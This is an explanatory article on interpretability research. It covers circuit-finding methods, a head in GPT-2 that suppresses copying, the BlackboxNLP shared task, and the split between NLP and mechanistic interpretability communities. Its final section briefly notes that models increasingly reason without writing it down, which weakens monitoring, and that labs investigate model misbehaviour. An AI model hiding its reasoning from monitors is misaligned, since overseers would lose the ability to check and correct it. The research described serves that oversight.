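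Syed and colleagues tested EAP on three tasks whose circuits other researchers had already worked out by hand. The first was indirect object identification (IOI), the task with John and Mary. The second was greater-than, in which GPT-2 small must complete a span of years with a later year. In the third, a small four-layer model completes the documentation of a Python function. They scored EAP by AUC, the area under a curve of true against false positives. This is the chance that EAP ranks a random edge from the hand-made circuit above a random edge from outside it, so guessing gives 0.5.

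EAP had the highest AUC on two of the three tasks. On the third, ACDC did better when it used KL divergence, a measure of how much the model's output probabilities change. EAP cannot use KL divergence because the gradient of KL divergence is zero on the clean run.

This supports the paper's title less than it first appears to. Syed and colleagues also claimed to beat two older methods, reasoning that ACDC had already outperformed them. One is Subnetwork Probing, which learns by gradient descent which components to keep, and the other scores whole heads with much the same approximation as attribution patching. But Atkinson and Prakash quote an overall AUC of 0.596 for ACDC, below the 0.692 for Subnetwork Probing. They do credit ACDC with a better result on networks that could not do the task because their weights had been shuffled. The older methods still seemed to find working circuits in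 these networks, and ACDC did not.

Later comparisons of EAP and ACDC disagree as well. *PAHQ* (2025), which presents a faster version of ACDC, lists these AUC scores for the task-specific measures:

| Method | IOI | Greater-than | Python documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| EAP | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.83 |

Hsu and colleagues, by contrast, found ACDC no better than the other methods on any of the three tasks. Their own method, which splits each activation algebraically into a relevant and an irrelevant part, reached an average AUC of 97%, and EAP was only slightly worse on IOI and greater-than. They scored attention heads rather than edges, which may explain some of the difference. EAP's speed is well established, but whether it is more accurate than ACDC is still unclear.

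Syed and colleagues reported that, on the Python task, EAP's estimates correlated only weakly with the true effects of patching (R² = 0.27) and were on average about twice as large. The worst outliers behaved like edge C. They recommended running EAP first and then ACDC on the surviving edges, which worked better than EAP alone. They also pointed out that circuits made by hand are imperfect, so an edge counted as a false positive may really belong to the mechanism.

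### Repairing the estimate

The best-known fix, published before the workshop, is EAP-IG. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) combined EAP with integrated gradients, which averages the slope at several points between the clean and the corrupted input. For edge B, the slope is 0 over half of the path and 3 over the other half, so the average is 1.5. Multiplying this by the change of −2 gives the true effect, −3. EAP-IG takes several times as long as EAP.

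Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to a patch, and little from curvature at the patched component itself. Their correction adds a second term that measures the network's curvature. It would fix edge C exactly, since −0.8 × 2² / 2 = −1.6 and 2.0 − 1.6 = 0.4. It would not help with edge B, where the curve is flat around the clean value, unless one applied it in several small steps.

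Zhang and Wang tested this on models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, and measured the error on the five components with the largest true effects. With five steps, the error on IOI fell from 18% to 3% in GPT-2 and from 20% to 4% in Llama 3.1 8B. In Pythia-410M, a single step raised the error from 22% to 47%, and five steps reduced it only to 18%. On a test of factual recall, Llama's error fell only from 53% to 49%. The correction has to be computed separately for each component, so Zhang and Wang propose using it only where a warning score is high. On GPT-2, this gave 97% of the benefit with 28% of the computation.

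In one of their examples, a GPT-2 head that detects repeated names ranked seventh by its true effect on IOI, but only 27th by uncorrected attribution patching. A researcher who built a circuit from the top twenty heads would have missed it. The correction moved it up to twelfth.

### A head that suppresses copying

Even an accurate list of edges does not explain what the components in a circuit do. In *Copy Suppression*, another workshop paper, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) tried to describe one attention head completely. The head, 10.7 in GPT-2 small, is in the second-to-last of twelve layers. Earlier researchers had found that it lowers the logit of the correct answer on tasks like IOI, which seemed odd for a trained component.

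McDougall and colleagues define copy suppression by three steps: earlier components of the model predict a token that is already in the text, a head attends to that token, and the head lowers the token's logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" because the word is already in the text. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

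To test the description, they sampled from the 5% of predictions that the head affected most and set a numerical condition for each step. The repeated token had to be among the model's ten most likely predictions at that point, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most. All three conditions held in 80% of the sample. The head's weights also fit the description, since for about 85% of the vocabulary, attending to a token makes that token one of the ten the head suppresses most.

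The figure of 76.9% comes from a further experiment on a large collection of web text. McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head does except copy suppression. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly expected to come next, and from that output only the part that lowers the logit of the token concerned. They then measured how far the model's predictions moved, as a KL divergence *D*, and compared this with replacing the head's whole direct effect by its average:

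share explained = 1 − *D*(only copy suppression left) / *D*(head replaced by its average)

A result of 76.9% means that the reduced head disturbed the predictions 23.1% as much as removing the head altogether. This slightly overstates how well the proposed mechanism explains the head, because the experiment keeps the head's real attention to the selected tokens instead of deriving it from the mechanism. McDougall and colleagues also say they cannot predict exactly when or how strongly the head will act. The test is still unusually thorough because it covers general text, not just one narrow task. They found similar heads in GPT-2 medium and weaker ones in Pythia models, but did not work out the mechanism in those models.

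Copy suppression also complicates ablation. Suppose a mover head adds 3 to the logit of "Mary" and head 10.7 responds by subtracting 1. If a researcher ablates the mover head, head 10.7 has nothing left to suppress, so the logit falls by only 2 and the mover head looks less important than it is. Researchers call this self-repair. McDougall and colleagues ablated the three main mover heads on IOI and measured how much each later component's contribution rose. Head 10.7 and a similar head in the last layer accounted for 39% of the total rise. Much of the rest came from backup heads, which start copying the name when the mover heads stop. They work by a different mechanism, which the paper only partly explains. A method that tests components one at a time therefore tends to underrate any component that has a backup.

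### Output that later heads erase

Direct logit attribution is a way to judge a component with less computation. It calculates how much the vector a component writes to the residual stream would raise or lower each logit if it reached the output unchanged. The calculation needs no intervention, but later layers may alter or remove the vector.

In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023), Jett Janiak, Can Rager and two colleagues report a case of this in a four-layer transformer. The residual stream has limited room, and earlier work had suggested that models free some of it by removing information that is no longer needed. Janiak and colleagues identified heads that consistently remove what an earlier head has written. If the earlier head's vector would raise the logit of "Mary" by 3 and a later head cancels it, direct logit attribution assigns +3 to the first head and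 −3 to the second. Neither number reflects a real influence on the answer, and the first head may have written the vector only for the layers in between.

They recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers, so that accidental effects cancel out, and checking the results with activation patching, which also measures indirect effects. They studied only one small model and one head in detail, so it is unknown how often erasure misleads researchers in large models. *Copy Suppression* is less exposed to the problem than most work of this kind. It measures head 10.7's direct effect, but only one layer follows the head, and McDougall and colleagues found, by ablating separate paths, that most of the head's effect on the model's loss was direct.

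### Which layers still read earlier words

Interventions on whole layers reveal less about mechanism but can narrow down where to look. In *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024), for example, Ben Artzy and Schwartz found that swapping "Italy" for "France" had no effect in the top third of the layers. They conclude that attention to earlier tokens may matter less in the upper layers than people assume. If so, circuit searches could often skip edges between tokens there.

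This cannot be a general rule, because GPT-2 small has important heads in the top third of the model that attend to earlier tokens. On IOI, the main mover heads are in layer 9 and head 10.7 is in layer 10, counting from zero. Swapping a name just before layer 9 should change what the mover heads copy. Ben Artzy and Schwartz claim only that interfering with the upper layers *often* does little harm, which allows for such exceptions.

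Two other papers in the BlackboxNLP proceedings intervened on models to find which layers or input words affected their output. Yang Zhang, Yanfei Dong and Kenji Kawaguchi removed single layers and found that most removals changed little, but removing certain early layers often reduced performance to the level of random guessing. Hamidreza Amirzadeh, Afra Alishahi and Hosein Mohebbi gave models texts with several words that each revealed a person's gender, and used a form of activation patching to see which word determined the model's choice of pronoun. BERT, which reads a whole text at once, relied mostly on the first of these words, while GPT-2 relied more on the last.

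### The 2025 shared task

Many of these methods were hard to compare because they had been tested on different models with different metrics. The next year's workshop held a competition to address this. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition, which used an existing benchmark with four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, and four kinds of task: IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. Part of the test data was private.

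Entrants in the circuit track submitted nine circuits for each model and task, containing between 0.1% and 50% of the model's edges. The organizers did not compare these with circuits made by hand. They patched everything outside the circuit with activations from a prompt that has a different answer, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right answer survived:

faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(whole model) − *m*(nothing))

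Here *m* is the difference between the logits of the two answers. If *m* is 4 for the whole model, −4 with every edge patched and 2 for the circuit, faithfulness is 6/8, or 0.75. One score, CMD, is the average distance of faithfulness from 1 across the nine sizes, so lower is better. The other, CPR, is the average faithfulness, so higher is better. CPR can exceed 1, because a circuit that leaves out components such as head 10.7 may favour the right answer more strongly than the whole model does.

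Three teams entered eight methods, and EAP and EAP-IG were among the baselines. The table gives results for GPT-2 small and Qwen 2.5 0.5B.

| Method | CMD: IOI, GPT-2 | CMD: IOI, Qwen | CMD: multiple choice, Qwen | CPR: IOI, GPT-2 | CPR: IOI, Qwen | CPR: multiple choice, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuit | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | – | – | – |
| Activation patching of each edge | – | – | – | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
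| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |
| Stable edges, optimised selection | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 |
| Whole paths | 0.02 | 0.57 | – | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The hybrid ensemble, by Mondorf and colleagues, had the best CPR on all three. It averages the scores of EAP, two versions of EAP-IG and a slower method that learns which edges to keep. Nikankin and colleagues did especially well on CMD by changing how they selected edges. An edge's EAP-IG score can be positive on some samples of a task and negative on others, so they resampled the data and dropped edges whose sign was unstable. But on multiple-choice questions with Llama, their method did worse than plain EAP, with a CMD of 0.45 against 0.09. The third team, Brunello and colleagues,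 scored whole paths from input to output, which worked well for GPT-2 and badly for Qwen.

Patching each edge exactly did not give the best circuits, and on Qwen it did worse than the EAP-IG approximation. Self-repair may explain this, because the effect of removing one edge depends on which others remain. Even perfect measurements of single edges therefore may not produce a good circuit, and a more accurate version of attribution patching would not solve this problem.

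It would not make the results stable either. Zhang and Wang cite evidence that circuits found with EAP-IG change with the choice of prompts and settings, and the edges with changing signs are an example from the competition. Researchers should therefore treat a circuit from a single run as an estimate and repeat the analysis on new samples before they interpret individual edges. The circuit also depends on the choice of nodes. Arora and colleagues' 2026 paper, for instance, uses single neurons, which divide the model much more finely than whole heads and feed-forward networks do.

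In the competition's second track, entrants had to find where a model stores a particular variable, such as the country a city belongs to. They supplied a way to translate activations into that variable, and the organizers changed the variable and checked whether the model's answer changed as predicted. Only one team took part. Its two methods used low-dimensional and non-linear projections of the activations and improved substantially on the baselines.

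## The workshop and the mechanistic interpretability community

Several of the workshop's papers on circuits and sparse autoencoders came from a newer community that calls its field mechanistic interpretability. NLP researchers had been studying similar questions for years, often with similar methods. One of the four talks in Miami was about what the new name meant. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses of the word, two that describe a kind of research and two that depend on who does it.

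### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

In the narrow technical sense, mechanistic research finds causal mechanisms inside a network. A causal mechanism is a function that turns some variables, the causes, into others, the effects. The research must explain at least part of how an input leads to an output through the activations in between. Saphra and Wiegreffe's example is a model that reads "ABABA" and predicts "B". Some attention heads look for an earlier "A", and others attend to the token that followed it. Researchers call these induction heads.

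This sense excludes studies that only compare inputs with outputs, such as Kauf and colleagues' prize-winning paper, and probes that show only a correlation. Some researchers want a stricter definition that would require an explanation of the whole causal path from input to output. Induction heads would not meet it, because they do not explain how the model recognises "ABABA" as a repeating pattern.

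In the broad technical sense, "mechanistic" research is any research that describes a model's activations or weights. In the narrow cultural sense, it is any work the mechanistic interpretability community produces. In the broad cultural sense, it is all interpretability research, especially on language models.

The workshop paper on pronouns by Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi shows how far these meanings can diverge. It uses activation patching to support a causal claim about the model's internals. But Saphra and Wiegreffe assign a paper to a community by its lead authors' background and networks, which puts this one on the NLP side, since Mohebbi helped to organize BlackboxNLP and Alishahi co-wrote the report on its first edition. Gemma Scope, from Google DeepMind, is close to the reverse case.

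| Meaning | Pronoun paper | Gemma Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | yes | no |
| Broad technical | yes | yes |
| Narrow cultural | no | yes |
| Broad cultural | yes | yes |

Gemma Scope splits activations into features but does not explain how a model gets from an input to an answer. So the pronoun paper is more mechanistic by the strictest of the four meanings, although many people would call only Gemma Scope mechanistic. The NLP researcher Jacob Andreas wrote in 2024 that the difference seemed to be "mainly a distinction of the authors' social network".

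The workshop's organizers used the term "mechanistic interpretability" more narrowly. In the 2024 proceedings, they listed it as one of twelve topics, described it as reverse engineering, and listed probing separately.

### How two communities formed

NLP researchers began to publish focused analyses of neural language models around 2016. Most studied how much linguistic structure recurrent networks had learned, and many struggled at first to find an audience. The first BlackboxNLP, in 2018, immediately became one of the most popular workshops at any ACL conference, and in 2020 ACL gave the subject its own track at the main conference. By then researchers had used probes, studied single neurons and analyzed attention patterns, and had long debated whether any of these methods revealed the causes of a model's behavior.

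The word "mechanistic" came from computer vision. Saphra counted citations in the papers at ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference, and found that more than three times as many papers cited CVPR, the main vision conference, as cited any ACL conference. Researchers usually explained image classifiers with saliency maps, which use gradients to highlight the pixels that matter most to the output, but they were increasingly sceptical of these maps. Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency, as Olah has since confirmed.

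Olah and colleagues at OpenAI wrote a series of online articles about circuits in vision models between March 2020 and April 2021. Some of them then moved to Anthropic and turned to language models. Their first report on transformers, in December 2021, compared the work to reconstructing readable source code from a compiled program. This research had been new in vision, but according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, in language it continued what an existing field was already doing. Even the contrast with saliency methods has since faded, because attribution patching also relies on gradients.

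Many newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, however, had trained outside NLP, and some outside machine learning. They had often come because they believed that language models might threaten human survival and that understanding the models would reduce the danger. From 2021, a mentoring programme called MATS became an important way into the community. Until mid-2023, most of the community's research appeared on blogs and forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups, or at invitation-only workshops. Some members opposed publication because they feared it would help others build more dangerous systems.

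Each side could therefore easily misjudge the other. Many NLP researchers did not know the forum discussions existed, and people on the forums may have mistaken the researchers' absence for a lack of interest.

### The complaint about reinvention

When the newer community began publishing at conferences, NLP researchers complained that it presented known methods as discoveries. Andreas joked about "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Belinkov wrote in 2023 that one paper ignored a large body of work from the previous five years, including direct precedents and better baselines.

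The record supports much of this. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda credited activation patching to a paper from that year, but two other groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. He also classed patching as mechanistic but the paper he credited as not. Sparse autoencoders have precedents too, in NLP research on sparse codes for language from at least 2018. Reading lists in popular introductions to mechanistic interpretability often began with work from 2021 or 2022, so a newcomer could easily miss this earlier research.

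Lack of credit was not the only problem. NLP researchers had learned by 2018 that a badly designed probe can seem to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones, and anyone who reinvented probing without knowing this was likely to repeat the mistake. But the charge of reinvention does not apply to all the mechanistic work. Earlier studies had described attention heads one at a time, whereas the work on induction heads explained how pairs of heads function together, and Saphra and Wiegreffe accept that this went further.

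In his guide, Nanda defended the separate label without strictly defining it. He wrote that the field "feels distinct" and pointed to its culture and its taste in research problems. These are a weak basis for classifying methods, but the community did bring energy and money, including millions in grants from charities connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where donations do the most good. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the community with interpretability's new popularity. They also give this as a reason NLP researchers adopted the label, since students were looking for supervisors and funders were looking for researchers to support.

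ACL's preprint rules had also kept people away. For years, ACL restricted when authors could post a preprint under their own names if they wanted to submit the paper for review. This gave researchers who were used to sharing results immediately a strong reason to submit elsewhere. ACL dropped the restriction in 2024.

Belinkov, one of BlackboxNLP's founders, had already tried to bring the communities together in a public post in 2023, which told mechanistic researchers that the workshop was interested in their work and asked them to submit to ACL venues. Even if they disagreed with other approaches, Belinkov wrote, "engagement through common conferences would help the community grow". That year's workshop invited several of them to a panel, which discussed the divide. Nanda conceded there that the mechanistic community had started to submit to general machine learning conferences but not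 to specialised NLP venues.

### What the 2024 volume contains

Saphra and Wiegreffe repeated the point in 2024, writing in their slides for the talk that members of the community "rarely attend" ACL conferences or BlackboxNLP, "despite outreach". One way to check this claim is to look at the volume in which their essay appeared.

The table counts each of the 35 papers once, under its main method, judged mostly from the title. The last column counts papers with Nanda, Arthur Conmy or Can Rager as an author, all of whom were prominent researchers in mechanistic interpretability.

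| Main method | Papers | Examples | With Nanda, Conmy or Rager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a network's internals | 10 | patching, removing layers, steering | 4 |
| Reading or decomposing internals | 10 | probes, sparse autoencoders | 1 |
| Explaining single predictions, or testing such explanations | 7 | counterfactual texts, attribution | 0 |
| Studying outputs | 7 | log probabilities, personality tests | 0 |
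| Essay | 1 | *Mechanistic?* | 0 |

Some placements are debatable. For example, *Can We Statically Locate Knowledge in Large Language Models?* is in the second row, but its subtitle mentions reducing toxicity, which may involve changing the model. Moving it to the first row would not affect the total for the two rows. Twenty papers, or 57%, are mechanistic in the broad technical sense. About eight are mechanistic in the narrow sense, because two of the ten papers in the first row, one on pruning and one on steering, change a model mainly to improve its behaviour.

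The five papers in the last column cover sentiment, direct logit attribution, Gemma Scope, copy suppression and attribution patching. They make up a seventh of the volume, and four of them are among the ten papers that intervene on internals. The community's share is at least this large, since three names do not cover everyone in it. The community was already represented in the 2023 proceedings, which include a paper Nanda co-wrote.

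The remark is therefore too strong if it means that mechanistic researchers did not submit to the workshop. It could still be right about attendance, which can't be determined from a list of authors. The dates also suggest that this community first shared its results elsewhere. The paper on direct logit attribution was a preprint by October 2023, according to the reference list of *Through the Looking Glass* (2026). The papers on sentiment, copy suppression and attribution patching also date from 2023, and only Gemma Scope was new in 2024. So four of the five had been public for about a year by the time of the workshop, and other researchers had already built on some of them. The change in ACL's preprint rules probably doesn't explain why these researchers submitted to the workshop, since the old rules restricted posting around the time of review and these four papers were out long before.

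BlackboxNLP's 2025 proceedings fit Saphra and Wiegreffe's remark better, because none of the three researchers has a paper in them.

### The workshop at ICML

Mechanistic interpretability researchers had meanwhile set up their own academic meeting. ICML's *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* took place on 27 July 2024, less than four months before BlackboxNLP met in Miami. Its web page does not give the number of papers, but judging by their programmes, the two workshops were similar in length. Both lasted a day and had a panel. The ICML workshop had two hours of posters and two hours of oral presentations and short "spotlight" talks, while BlackboxNLP had two and a half hours of posters and one hour for four talks.

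The two workshops shared people as well as a subject. Nanda was an organizer of the ICML workshop. Atticus Geiger is also listed as an organizer in Saphra and Wiegreffe's references, but not on the ICML page. Nanda and Geiger both had papers in the BlackboxNLP volume, and Geiger co-wrote two, one on sentiment and one on recurrent networks. The ICML speakers were David Bau, Asma Ghandeharioun and Olah, none of whom had a paper at BlackboxNLP.

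The overlap was greater at a regional meeting that year, the New England Mechanistic Interpretability (NEMI) workshop. Its programme lists Belinkov on a panel about the state of the field. Hadas Orgad, Tal Haklay and Arnab Sen Sharma, all reviewers for BlackboxNLP 2024, presented posters. NLP researchers seem to have joined mechanistic interpretability events more easily, while the mechanistic interpretability community was slow to come to theirs.

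### Later uses of the term

Later writers have not settled on one meaning. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) recounts the clash between the communities and proposes defining mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand. Its classification of methods is broader than this definition because it includes approaches that only observe a network, so in practice its usage is closer to the broad technical sense.

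They also describe the two communities as united by the goal of AI safety. That goes beyond Saphra and Wiegreffe, who list social responsibility, curiosity and better tools as the shared motives and associate the fear of catastrophe mainly with the newer community. The survey does illustrate how publishing on forums hid the field from outsiders. A Web of Science search for "mechanistic interpretability" and "machine learning" returned only 23 publications from 2024, compared with 960 for "interpretable machine learning".

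In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue for a strict definition that requires an explanation to be causal and falsifiable, to concern the model itself, and to refer to things that exist in it. Their definition would restore the link to causes that Saphra and Wiegreffe found in the original term.

Ordinary usage has gone the other way. In the comments on a LessWrong post, *what did scheming mech interp mean pre 2023*, one reader asks whether people apply the term to linear probes that have nothing to do with mechanisms. Another confirms that they do and links to the posters from the 2026 mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML. A third recommends *Mechanistic?* to everyone entering the field, so the essay has readers in the community it criticised.

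### Circuit-Tracer and the reproducibility challenge

A talk at BlackboxNLP 2025 presented Circuit-Tracer, a software library for finding circuits whose nodes are features instead of whole attention heads. Its lead author, Michael Hanna, had reviewed for the workshop and helped develop EAP-IG with Belinkov. Two of his coauthors, Jack Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen, worked at Anthropic. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., January 2025) lists Lindsey's affiliation. A shared tool is probably better evidence of contact between the communities than a shared label, since people in both can run it and find its faults.

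BlackboxNLP scheduled its ninth edition for 28 October 2026 in Budapest, again alongside EMNLP. Belinkov, Mueller, Chen and Mohebbi remained from the 2024 organizing team. The workshop added a special track for papers of up to six pages that try to reproduce established interpretability results. The organizers explain in the call for papers that such work is valuable but hard to publish, and that popular methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

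The related reproducibility challenge proposed four kinds of check:

- compare a published method with stronger baselines, including random and trivial ones;
- remove parts of the method to see which ones produce the reported gains;
- try it on other models, tasks or software;
- change the measure of success, or test whether people find the method useful.

The organizers welcomed negative results. They cited problems with both probes, a favourite method in NLP, and sparse autoencoders, a favourite in mechanistic interpretability. They also cited two LessWrong posts, one of them co-written by Nanda, alongside papers from ACL venues, treating the forum posts as research worth answering. Their concern about random networks applies to both fields a lesson that NLP researchers had learned about probes by 2018.

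### Shifts at the laboratories

Many mechanistic interpretability researchers belong to the AI alignment community, which works to make AI systems behave as people intend. Some members of that community doubted that interpretability would help, and Saphra and Wiegreffe ended their essay by warning that the field might lose people and money if that view became the consensus. They expected others to continue the work anyway.

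In December 2025, Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. The team would now choose problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well, and measure its progress by experiment. Six of the eight authors had papers in the 2024 BlackboxNLP volume.

Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, while continuing basic research on how models think and generalise.

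Lindsey's reasons concern the growing need for interpretability. Developers can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, but this works less well as models do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at such unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models. Anthropic also has to investigate cases where its models misbehaved, which often requires knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

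The departure from interpretability that Saphra and Wiegreffe feared has not happened at these two laboratories, but both now give lower priority to explaining a model's mechanisms, the aim that gave mechanistic interpretability its name. Monitoring a model through its activations does not require a full account of its mechanisms, and NLP researchers have long experience with the simplest tool for it, the probe. Ji and colleagues presented a small example in Miami, a poster on a probe for hallucination risk.
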